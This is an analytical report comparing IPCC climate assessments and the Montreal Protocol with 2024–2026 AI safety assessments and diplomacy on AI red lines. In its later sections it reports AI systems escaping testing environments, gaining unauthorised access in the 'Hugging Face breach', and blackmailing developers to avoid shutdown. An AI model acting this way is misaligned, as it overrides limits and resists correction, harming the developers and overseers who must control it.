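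Unlike the people in most of these experiments, diplomats follow instructions from their governments, have specialists to read reports for them, and negotiate with the same people for years. A verbal caveat that puts off a newspaper reader might not bother a diplomat, whose job includes writing cautious sentences. But ministers answer to voters, so public opinion can still affect what diplomats can agree to.

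*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017) reports an experiment that Valentina Bosetti and colleagues ran with negotiators and other policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They asked participants how much warming they expected by 2100, showed them a summary of forecasts from climate models, and asked again. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier opinions. They moved further toward the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. Business students who did the same task started with similar opinions but moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to how far they moved.

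That is a reason to be cautious about every experiment on lay readers. It also suggests that the AI assessments might persuade officials more by showing individual forecasts beside a range than by describing a split in words. However, officials would have better grounds for ignoring forecasts of AI catastrophe than climate forecasts, because climate models rest on well-understood physics and decades of measurements.

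Reactions may vary between countries. Guo and colleagues found that stated uncertainty reduced credibility slightly in countries where people tend to dislike uncertainty, such as Japan and South Korea (*d* = −0.15), and had no effect elsewhere. Most of the evidence for the first group came from one international study. A treaty needs support from both groups, so a hedge that does no harm in the United States could still reduce a report's credibility in Japan.

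AI specialists who advise governments are another important audience, but they are hard to study in large numbers. Field randomly assigned his 111 experts to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI. With about 28 people per reading, an experiment can reliably detect only a large difference, around three quarters of a standard deviation. Most of the effects measured on the public are far smaller. Negotiators are easier to find in one place, and researchers could repeat the Paris experiment at the next Dialogue with sentences from the UN Panel's reports.

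## What the IPCC did for climate campaigns

Most experiments on stated uncertainty last a few minutes, but climate campaigners have worked with hedged scientific reports since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment. Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and its members are 195 governments. It informs climate policy but does not prescribe it, and the UN General Assembly later placed the same limit on its own AI panel.

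### How the IPCC writes a report

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They work in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Because the full volumes can run to thousands of pages, each group also writes a short summary for policymakers.

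Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays only if no government blocks it. The scientists can reject wording that their chapters do not support, so governments can weaken or delete a finding but cannot invent one. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence about human influence on the climate, and the meeting argued at length over its adjective before choosing "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

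This procedure is slow, but it lets campaigners tell a minister that the minister's own officials accepted a sentence in the report. Campaigners can't say this about either of the standing AI assessments.

The scientists also use calibrated language. *Special Report* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, defines the terms for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
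|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| More unlikely than likely | Below 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale of very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well the studies agree, so they can use the scale even where they cannot calculate a probability.

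A single sentence can use both the likelihood and confidence scales and include a condition. The IPCC's *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers* (2018) states with high confidence that warming is "likely" to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continues at the current rate. A careful reader learns that the chance is at least 66 percent if that condition holds, and that good evidence supports the statement. Many readers still misjudge the terms, but they can look up the definitions.

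### Did more certainty bring stronger limits?

The IPCC's main finding on human influence became firmer with each major report. The table sets it beside what governments did next.

| Report | Finding on human influence | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection in observations not likely for a decade or more | 1992 climate convention: a general duty to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without binding cuts |
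| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" influence | 1997 Kyoto Protocol: binding limits for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming | The United States rejected Kyoto; most other industrialised countries ratified it |
| 2007 | "Very likely" | 2009 Copenhagen Accord: voluntary pledges, which the conference merely "took note" of |
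| 2013 | Humans "extremely likely" the dominant cause | 2015 Paris Agreement: almost every country sets a target, but chooses it for itself |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate | 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact: a call to phase down coal power, without binding limits |

Governments agreed on the first climate treaty when scientists thought clear detection of human influence on the climate was still years away. They accepted their only binding national limits on emissions two years after the IPCC's cautious statement in Madrid. President George W. Bush rejected those limits in March 2001, two months after the IPCC raised its finding to "likely". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on American withdrawals from climate bodies reports that opponents in the United States objected mainly to the exemption of large developing countries such as China and India. Better evidence about the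 cause of warming could not have answered that objection, because it was about who would have to pay to cut emissions.

Legal force is only one measure of a treaty, however. Kyoto set limits for a few dozen countries, while nearly all countries have targets under Paris. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from projections of 3 to 3.5°C before Paris. Cheap solar panels and batteries probably account for much of that drop. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2024.

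Six IPCC reports and a handful of climate agreements are too few to show that certainty made no difference, and governments might have done even less without the reports. But many governments found other reasons to delay once the doubt had gone, which suggests that doubt was not the main obstacle. Officials who say they need firmer evidence before they restrict AI may well find other reasons to delay once they have it.

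### The report on 1.5°C

The IPCC's best-known number came from a report that governments had requested. During the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, more than 70 scientists took part in a two-year review of the existing 2°C goal. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, the review concluded that staying below 2°C would not keep everyone safe. The review described the science on 1.5°C as "less robust" but still recommended aiming as low as possible. Small island states had campaigned for the lower figure for years, and in December 2015 governments agreed to pursue it. They also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on what 1.5°C would mean and how to achieve it.

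This is probably the most encouraging episode in the IPCC's history for AI campaigners. Governments adopted a stricter goal on evidence that scientists had openly called weaker, and commissioned the full assessment afterwards. But the goal was collective, and no country had to do anything specific to meet it.

Delegates approved the summary in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. A news agency had reported that Saudi Arabia was threatening to block key findings, but Carbon Brief wrote at the time that the attempt had apparently failed.

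The year 2030 appears in two of the main findings. One is the forecast that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. The other describes computer-modelled pathways in which warming stays below 1.5°C or exceeds it only slightly. In these pathways, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 (40 to 60 percent in the middle half of the pathways) and reach net zero around 2050, when people remove as much of the gas as they emit.

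Allen, Babiker and colleagues described risks that grow with every increase in temperature, so neither finding marks a date after which action would be useless. They projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99 percent at 2°C.

### How the finding became "12 years"

On 8 October 2018, the day the IPCC released the report, the *Guardian* published a story by Watts (2018), *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace the 12 years to the forecast that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. That range is 12 to 34 years from 2018. The slogan included only the lower end and described 1.5°C of warming as a catastrophe.

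The slogan soon spread to protests and politics. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) reports that the protest group Extinction Rebellion and the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg both used it. The American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She later said she had not meant this literally.

Asayama and colleagues credit the headlines with prompting school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. This gives the headlines too much credit, since Thunberg had begun her strike in August 2018, before the report came out. They more likely helped an existing movement grow.

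Some campaigners quoted the report more carefully. Climate Action Network, an international alliance of environmental groups, wrote in its *Overview briefing on the IPCC Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* that the world would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2050 under current trends. The briefing called emission cuts before 2030 "decisive" for meeting the goal. The message was still urgent, and there was little to correct except the rounding of the IPCC's 2052 to 2050.

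### The scientists' objections

The best-known objection came from Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who had worked on the relevant part of the report and spent days explaining to government delegates which statements the evidence supported. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Allen (2019) supported the school strikes but thought the slogan was misleading under both of its possible meanings.

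If it meant that disaster would strike in 12 years, it confused an early estimate with the best one. The time left before 1.5°C is the remaining warming divided by the rate of warming. With 1.0°C of warming so far and a rate of 0.2°C per decade, the answer is

(1.5 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 2.5 decades, or 25 years

Both figures were already slightly higher, so Allen's best estimate was around 2040. Warming of 1.2°C and a rate of 0.25°C were also within the range of uncertainty, and they give the figure in the slogan:

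(1.5 − 1.2) / 0.25 = 1.2 decades, or 12 years

Allen wrote that when 2030 came, another quarter of a degree of warming would still not feel like Armageddon to most of the young people who were striking, and that they might then stop believing scientists.

If the slogan instead meant that the world had 12 years to act, it made delay sound safe. In the pathways that halve emissions by 2030, cuts begin immediately, and the chance of staying below 1.5°C is only 50–67%.

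The early date now looks like a good forecast of when warming will reach 1.5°C. Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's main indicators every year, estimated that human-caused warming had reached 1.36°C in 2024 and was rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate it will reach 1.5°C around 2030. Allen's other point still holds, because nothing in the report supports the slogan's claim that a catastrophe begins at that temperature.

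The Global Call's organisers took a similar risk with their early date for AI that copies itself.

Asayama and colleagues feared that a deadline would tempt politicians to move it. A government could redefine success as returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it, or support artificially dimming sunlight to gain time. They also warned that talk of an emergency could justify authoritarian measures, and that people would lose trust in climate science when the predicted disaster did not arrive. These worries are reasonable, but the paper contains no measurements showing that the deadline slogan had any of these effects.

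They mainly criticized the IPCC itself for not publicly correcting the slogan, arguing that its silence looked like approval. But a correction would have looked political to activists, and Allen noticed that opponents of climate action use scientists' criticism of slogans to dismiss the whole subject. He avoided part of this problem by writing under his own name. The members of the UN Panel face the same choice between correcting a campaign and staying silent whenever one misquotes them.

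He also suggested an argument that needed no deadline. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would cost perhaps £200 a tonne, so emitting 40 billion tonnes a year adds £8 trillion annually to the bill left to today's teenagers. He compared this injustice to slavery, which abolitionists did not fight by proposing a tolerable number of slaves. The comparison suits some AI red lines better than climate change, because a government can ban social scoring outright as wrong, whereas nobody can stop all emissions at once.

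### Refusals, targets and court cases

Two months after approving the summary, governments met in Katowice, Poland, for the UN climate conference COP24. Almost all of them wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. Saudi Arabia said the report contained substantial open questions and uncertainties, according to the Wuppertal Institute, a German research organisation. The Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report* quotes the US State Department as saying that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement".

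In the end, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it. Saudi Arabia clearly cited scientists' hedges as a reason to resist a finding, but as a major oil exporter it had other reasons to dislike the report. The episode also shows that line-by-line approval does little to bind a government that changes its mind or never meant to act on the text.

The report had more influence on national targets. The British government asked its official climate advisers for new advice a week after publication, and in June 2019 Parliament replaced a planned 80 percent cut in emissions with a target of net zero by 2050. European Union leaders adopted the same date that December, and Japan and South Korea did so in 2020. China chose 2060 and India 2070. Sweden had already passed a net-zero law in 2017, but the report gave governments a common date to adopt or depart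 from.

In Glasgow in 2021, all the governments in the UN talks, including the four that had resisted in Katowice, recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Like campaigners, the diplomats simplified the IPCC's figure, dropping the word "about" and the range it had given. Agreeing on the number did not produce the cut. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 were more than 10 percent above their 2010 level.

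Campaigners have also used IPCC reports in court. The Dutch foundation Urgenda sued its government for doing too little, relying on a finding in the 2007 assessment that industrialised countries should cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020 to have a good chance of staying below 2°C. The government did not dispute the climate science. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for a cut of at least 25 percent. The judges did not need to be certain of the right figure, because even the low end of the range was stricter than the government's policy.

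A court could use an AI assessment in the same way only if it contained a comparable range. A government could also more easily disown a text its officials had never approved.

### Too cautious, and sometimes wrong

Some researchers think that the IPCC's caution leads it to understate the dangers of climate change. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists tend to hold dramatic findings to a stricter standard than other findings, because they value restraint and fear that critics will call them alarmist.

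The IPCC's 2001 report implied that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year from 1990, but satellites measured about 3.3. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, without counting possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which the IPCC could not yet estimate. The report stated this omission openly, but anyone who quoted the range without mentioning it understated the danger.

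The IPCC's projections of average temperature have been much closer to what happened, so Brysse and colleagues do not show that the assessments underestimate everything. Campaigners for AI red lines can reasonably point out that a broad consensus may omit serious possibilities. But they cannot assume that the risks are worse than a report states, because the IPCC's critics could compare its projections with decades of measurements, and nobody has such measurements for loss of control of AI.

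The IPCC's most famous error was an overstatement. In its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so fast. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article about a scientist's speculation. The claim appeared in a chapter on Asia, not in the summary that governments approve line by line.

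When glaciologists and an Indian government paper challenged the claim, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, a month after the disappointing Copenhagen conference. The controversy over emails hacked from British climate scientists had already put climate science under suspicion.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review. In August 2010, the council concluded that the assessment process had been successful overall. It called for stronger checks on how authors respond to reviewers, a policy on conflicts of interest and shorter terms for the IPCC's leaders. It also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations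 and revised its guidance on uncertainty.

The glacier claim included a likelihood and a condition, so it looked as careful as a sound finding. Calibrated language helps only when the writers have weighed the evidence to choose it. This caution also applies to the UN Panel's critics, who want it to adopt such language.

The two kinds of mistake also had very different consequences. One exaggerated sentence in nearly 3,000 pages led to worldwide headlines and an official inquiry, while a sea level projection that was too low caused no comparable scandal. Assessors who remember this have good reason to leave out claims they cannot fully defend, the habit Brysse and colleagues describe.

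### The IPCC in 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and 65 other international bodies. A memorandum in the Federal Register (2026) defines withdrawal from a UN body as ceasing to take part in it or fund it, as far as the law permits. The United States had in effect already left in 2025, when, Carbon Brief reports, the government missed two IPCC sessions (its first absences since 1988), nominated no authors and paid nothing.

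The loss of money is serious because the United States has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million. Fifty-five scientists at American institutions are still helping to write the next assessment. Universities and philanthropists are helping to pay for their travel, but the American government will have no say in the assessment's wording.

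Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, connect the US withdrawal to Trump's own views on global warming. The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, stayed through decades in which the finding on human influence was uncertain and left after it had become unequivocal.

The remaining governments disagree about when the IPCC should finish its next three reports. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want them in time for the global stocktake, a review of global progress under the Paris Agreement that governments will complete at a conference in late 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the governments that want more time. They argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour, make reviewing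 easier and allow more countries to take part.

The IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the talks. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the four options that remained.

| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
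| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest options would deliver only the first report before then. Under options 1 and 4, ministers would still have all three reports at the final conference.

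The delegates met again online in early December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on a schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. Skea called the December talks encouraging, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, told a French newspaper that the IPCC's press release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue under very difficult conditions.

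A slower schedule may well produce better reports. But governments can also keep a finding they would rather not discuss out of a conference by arguing about the schedule, without disputing the science. The UN Panel's independence protects AI campaigners from this tactic, since no government can hold back the Panel's report by refusing to approve the text.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer than to limit climate change. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987,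 before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Every UN member state eventually joined.

Low costs explain much of this success. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, Cass Sunstein cited official estimates that the ozone treaty's benefits to the United States were more than 100 times its costs, mainly because it would prevent skin cancer. At that ratio, the treaty was worthwhile even to an official who gave the scientists only a 1 percent chance of being right. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that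 stayed out and provided money to help poorer countries comply.

Campaigners can cite the protocol to show that governments sometimes restrict a technology before the science is settled. It is a good precedent for AI red lines that require developers to give up little, such as a ban on unauthorised self-copying, but a poor one for a ban on superintelligence, because superintelligence has no obvious substitute and its developers expect it to be enormously valuable.

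### An IPCC for AI

The IPCC's prestige has led to several proposals for a similar panel on AI. Canada and France announced an international panel on AI in 2018, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, which concentrated more on practical projects. In October 2023, a group including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the AI executives Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei proposed an expert panel on AI safety inspired by the IPCC. In 2024, governments accepted the UN advisory body's proposal in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the details, which Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous".

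In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues give the usual reason for an international scientific body on AI risks. They write that experience with climate change suggests a shared, scientific picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action. The history of the climate treaties supports this only in part. Governments signed the 1992 convention while the science was still uncertain. Much clearer science gave them common units to argue in, but it did not settle who should cut emissions.

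A treaty could also use scientific consensus without depending on it for every decision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of existing proposals, treats building consensus as one of five supporting processes, alongside standards, audits, verification and incentives. Its proposed treaty would require strict oversight of AI development above a threshold of computing power. If audits found unacceptable risks, a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development without waiting for an international assessment.

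Climate negotiators have a great advantage over anyone drafting a treaty on AI red lines because they can count tonnes of carbon dioxide. Scientists have measured the gas's concentration in the air continuously since 1958 and can compare temperatures with those of the late nineteenth century. Peak warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, so negotiators can convert a temperature goal into the amount of gas that the world can still emit. There is no similar relation between an AI system's computing power or test scores and the chance that people will lose control of it.

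The IPCC's scientists also had 31 years between their first report, in 1990, and the 2021 report that called human influence on warming "unequivocal", and the physics of the climate didn't change in that time. AI assessors study systems that companies replace within months. The IPCC took two and a half years to produce its report on 1.5°C after accepting the request, and an AI report that took as long would describe models that hardly anyone still used. Requiring governments to approve every line would commit them more firmly to the findings but delay publication further.

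A country that achieves half of its promised emissions cut still prevents some warming, so climate campaigners can accept a weak agreement and press for a stronger one later, as campaigners did after the Montreal Protocol. This approach is less suited to some AI red lines, because a single breach could cause the harm that the ban was meant to prevent.

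## What AI assessments have changed in government policy

In November 2023, before any international assessment of AI existed, 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Since then, assessors have published five documents, each around the time of a political meeting or statement. If assessments push governments towards prohibitions, the political texts should show it.

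| Assessment | Political text | Mention of the assessment | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim AI Safety Report, 17 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 21 May 2024 | None | 16 companies promise to set their own risk thresholds |
| AI Safety Report, 29 January 2025 | Paris summit statement, 11 February 2025 | None | General aims for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Safety Report, 3 February 2026 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No commitment rests on it | Voluntary cooperation, largely on access and development |
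| UN Panel's first report, 1 July 2026 | Co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue of 6–7 July | None in its four areas of convergence | Shared concerns about development, inequality, rights and cooperation |
| UN Panel's first brief, 21 September 2026 | Leaders' call for control of frontier AI, 21 September 2026 | None | Requests for testing, incident reports and a possible new institution |

None of these texts contains an international ban. The lack of citations is weaker evidence, because diplomats rarely use footnotes and may have read a report they do not mention.

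### From Seoul to Delhi

The Seoul commitments came closest to a red line. The 16 developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, although each company sets its own thresholds and nobody can enforce the promise. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

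The interim report probably had little influence on the companies' announcement. It came out only four days earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks with thresholds in 2023.

At the Paris summit, governments had a much fuller report but adopted no thresholds. About 60 countries signed a statement on aims such as wider access to AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions of national security.

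The New Delhi declaration a year later attracted more support, with 88 countries and international organisations endorsing it at first, including China and the United States. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could still endorse the declaration because it imposes no obligations.

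Between 2024 and early 2026, the evidence of danger grew while the political texts became weaker. The reports are unlikely to have caused the weakening, since the American administration changed in January 2025 and the French and Indian hosts wanted to discuss investment and development. But the sequence suggests that better evidence alone will not lead governments to adopt prohibitions.

### Governments that withheld support

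The United States nominated a member of the advisory panel for the first full AI Safety Report, but *Time* reported in February 2026 that the country had declined to back the second. Backing it would have committed the government to little, since the nominees don't endorse any policy. The refusal matters more to campaigners, who can no longer tell American officials that their own government supported the work.

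The American position on the UN Panel also hardened. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The members had not yet published anything, so the United States was objecting to who would assess AI, and firmer findings would not have resolved that objection.

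American policy has remained voluntary since then. According to Brookings, an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The UN Panel's July report had a large audience in Geneva. More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

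"We can no longer say we did not know," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the report's launch, according to UN News' *'The science is here'*. In his opening speech to the Dialogue, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he drew three warnings from the science, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. He then named red lines as one of four priorities.

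Guterres used "red lines" to mean that humans must make, and answer for, every high-stakes decision in areas such as justice, health care and policing. He based this on human rights and dignity, an argument that the Panel's evidence can inform but not prove. The only ban he demanded in international law was on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Panel's mandate. He called them "morally repugnant", an argument that does not depend on an estimate of risk.

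Other speakers used the report differently. One, in a United Nations transcript, cited the concentration of computing power in the United States and China to argue that rich countries also decide which risks researchers measure. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, panellists wanted human rights principles turned into obligations and red lines. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants in a consultation also wanted bans or moratoriums on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.

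Little of this reached the official record. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the two co-chairs observed:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
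- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs were summarising a discussion, so a red line in their text would not have bound anyone. But their list matches what governments had asked for. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue, and Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Panel's report covers both subjects, and governments took up capacity building, which was already their priority.

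### The leaders' call of September 2026

Governments went further in September, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. By the time they published it, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full list, which includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, the president of the European Commission and three foreign ministers.

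The leaders asked companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The last of these ideas resembles a red line, because governments would agree in advance on an important threshold. But crossing it would lead to a meeting, and the developer could presumably continue during the talks. The leaders also wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This principle is unconditional, but they did not say what would violate it.

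The governments of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not on the list of signatories at publication, although it stayed open to others. The absences of the United States and China matter most because, according to UN News, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Some signatories have other kinds of influence. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

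Campaigners welcomed the world leaders' appeal but slightly overstated it. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) wrote that the leaders had "called for the creation" of an international institution, when they had only asked governments to "explore" creating one. He also wrote that heads of state were recognising "for the first time" that companies could not manage the risks alone, although governments had been setting up their own institutes to test AI since 2023. He called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which the leaders had not mentioned, and warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return for accepting inspections.

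### Volker Türk's call for red lines

On 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He said that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains should agree on "red lines", the term campaigners use. He also wanted independent verification and "cast-iron guarantees" of safety, according to Raja (2026) of the Third World Network.

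Taken literally, the demand for guarantees would stop the development of advanced AI agents, because the UN Panel had found in July that no scientific guarantee of their obedience exists. Türk did not present the demand as a ban, however, and he did not rely on the Panel for his warning. In Raja's account, he mentioned the Panel as an example of recent progress and attributed the fear of extinction to "industry insiders". He suggested where a line might lie when he said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful".

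Stanciuc (2026) points out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both examples had precedents, the first in the Hugging Face breach and the second in companies' published tests. Türk did not name any system, but a spokeswoman for his office cited the breach as a sign that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

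A week later, Türk published an open letter calling companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he asked host countries to verify what AI systems can do, and to make companies report serious incidents and check their effects on human rights. Cautious academics also support process rules like these. According to Brakel, Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe.

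His office had favoured some prohibitions for years. In 2021 his predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. In a June 2026 report, the office recommended that states avoid or prohibit AI in areas such as policing and border control where they cannot effectively reduce the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The UN Panel published its first findings a month later, so those findings could not have led to the office's position.

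### Why governments moved in 2026

The leaders' text contains some evidence of what prompted it. The leaders wrote that "recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. This description closely matches the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had confirmed in July. They then mentioned warnings from "leading scientists and executives".

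The UN Panel published its brief on the same incident on the same day as the appeal. Stubb and Støre could not have collected 22 signatures in response to it that day, although some of the leaders may have known what it would contain. The July report came out earlier, but the leaders do not mention it.

The breach is therefore the best-supported explanation for the governments' appeal. It was recent and real, and politicians could describe it without citing a probability estimate. It also fits the timing better than the assessments do, because governments had received two full AI Safety Reports without making a comparable appeal, then made this one about two months after the breach became public.

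Company leaders probably helped persuade the heads of government to ask for independent evaluation. On 12 September, nine days before the request, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow their progress enough to build adequate safeguards. His proposals included outside evaluation of models, and Global Issues reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with them. A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

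An executive's warning is persuasive because it seems to go against the company's interests, though it may not actually do so. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's later plan for legislation "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. Executives also can't be the whole explanation. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023, before any breach like the one at Hugging Face.

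Talks between the United States and China are a weaker explanation for the September appeal, since neither country joined it, but they matter more for what could happen next. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

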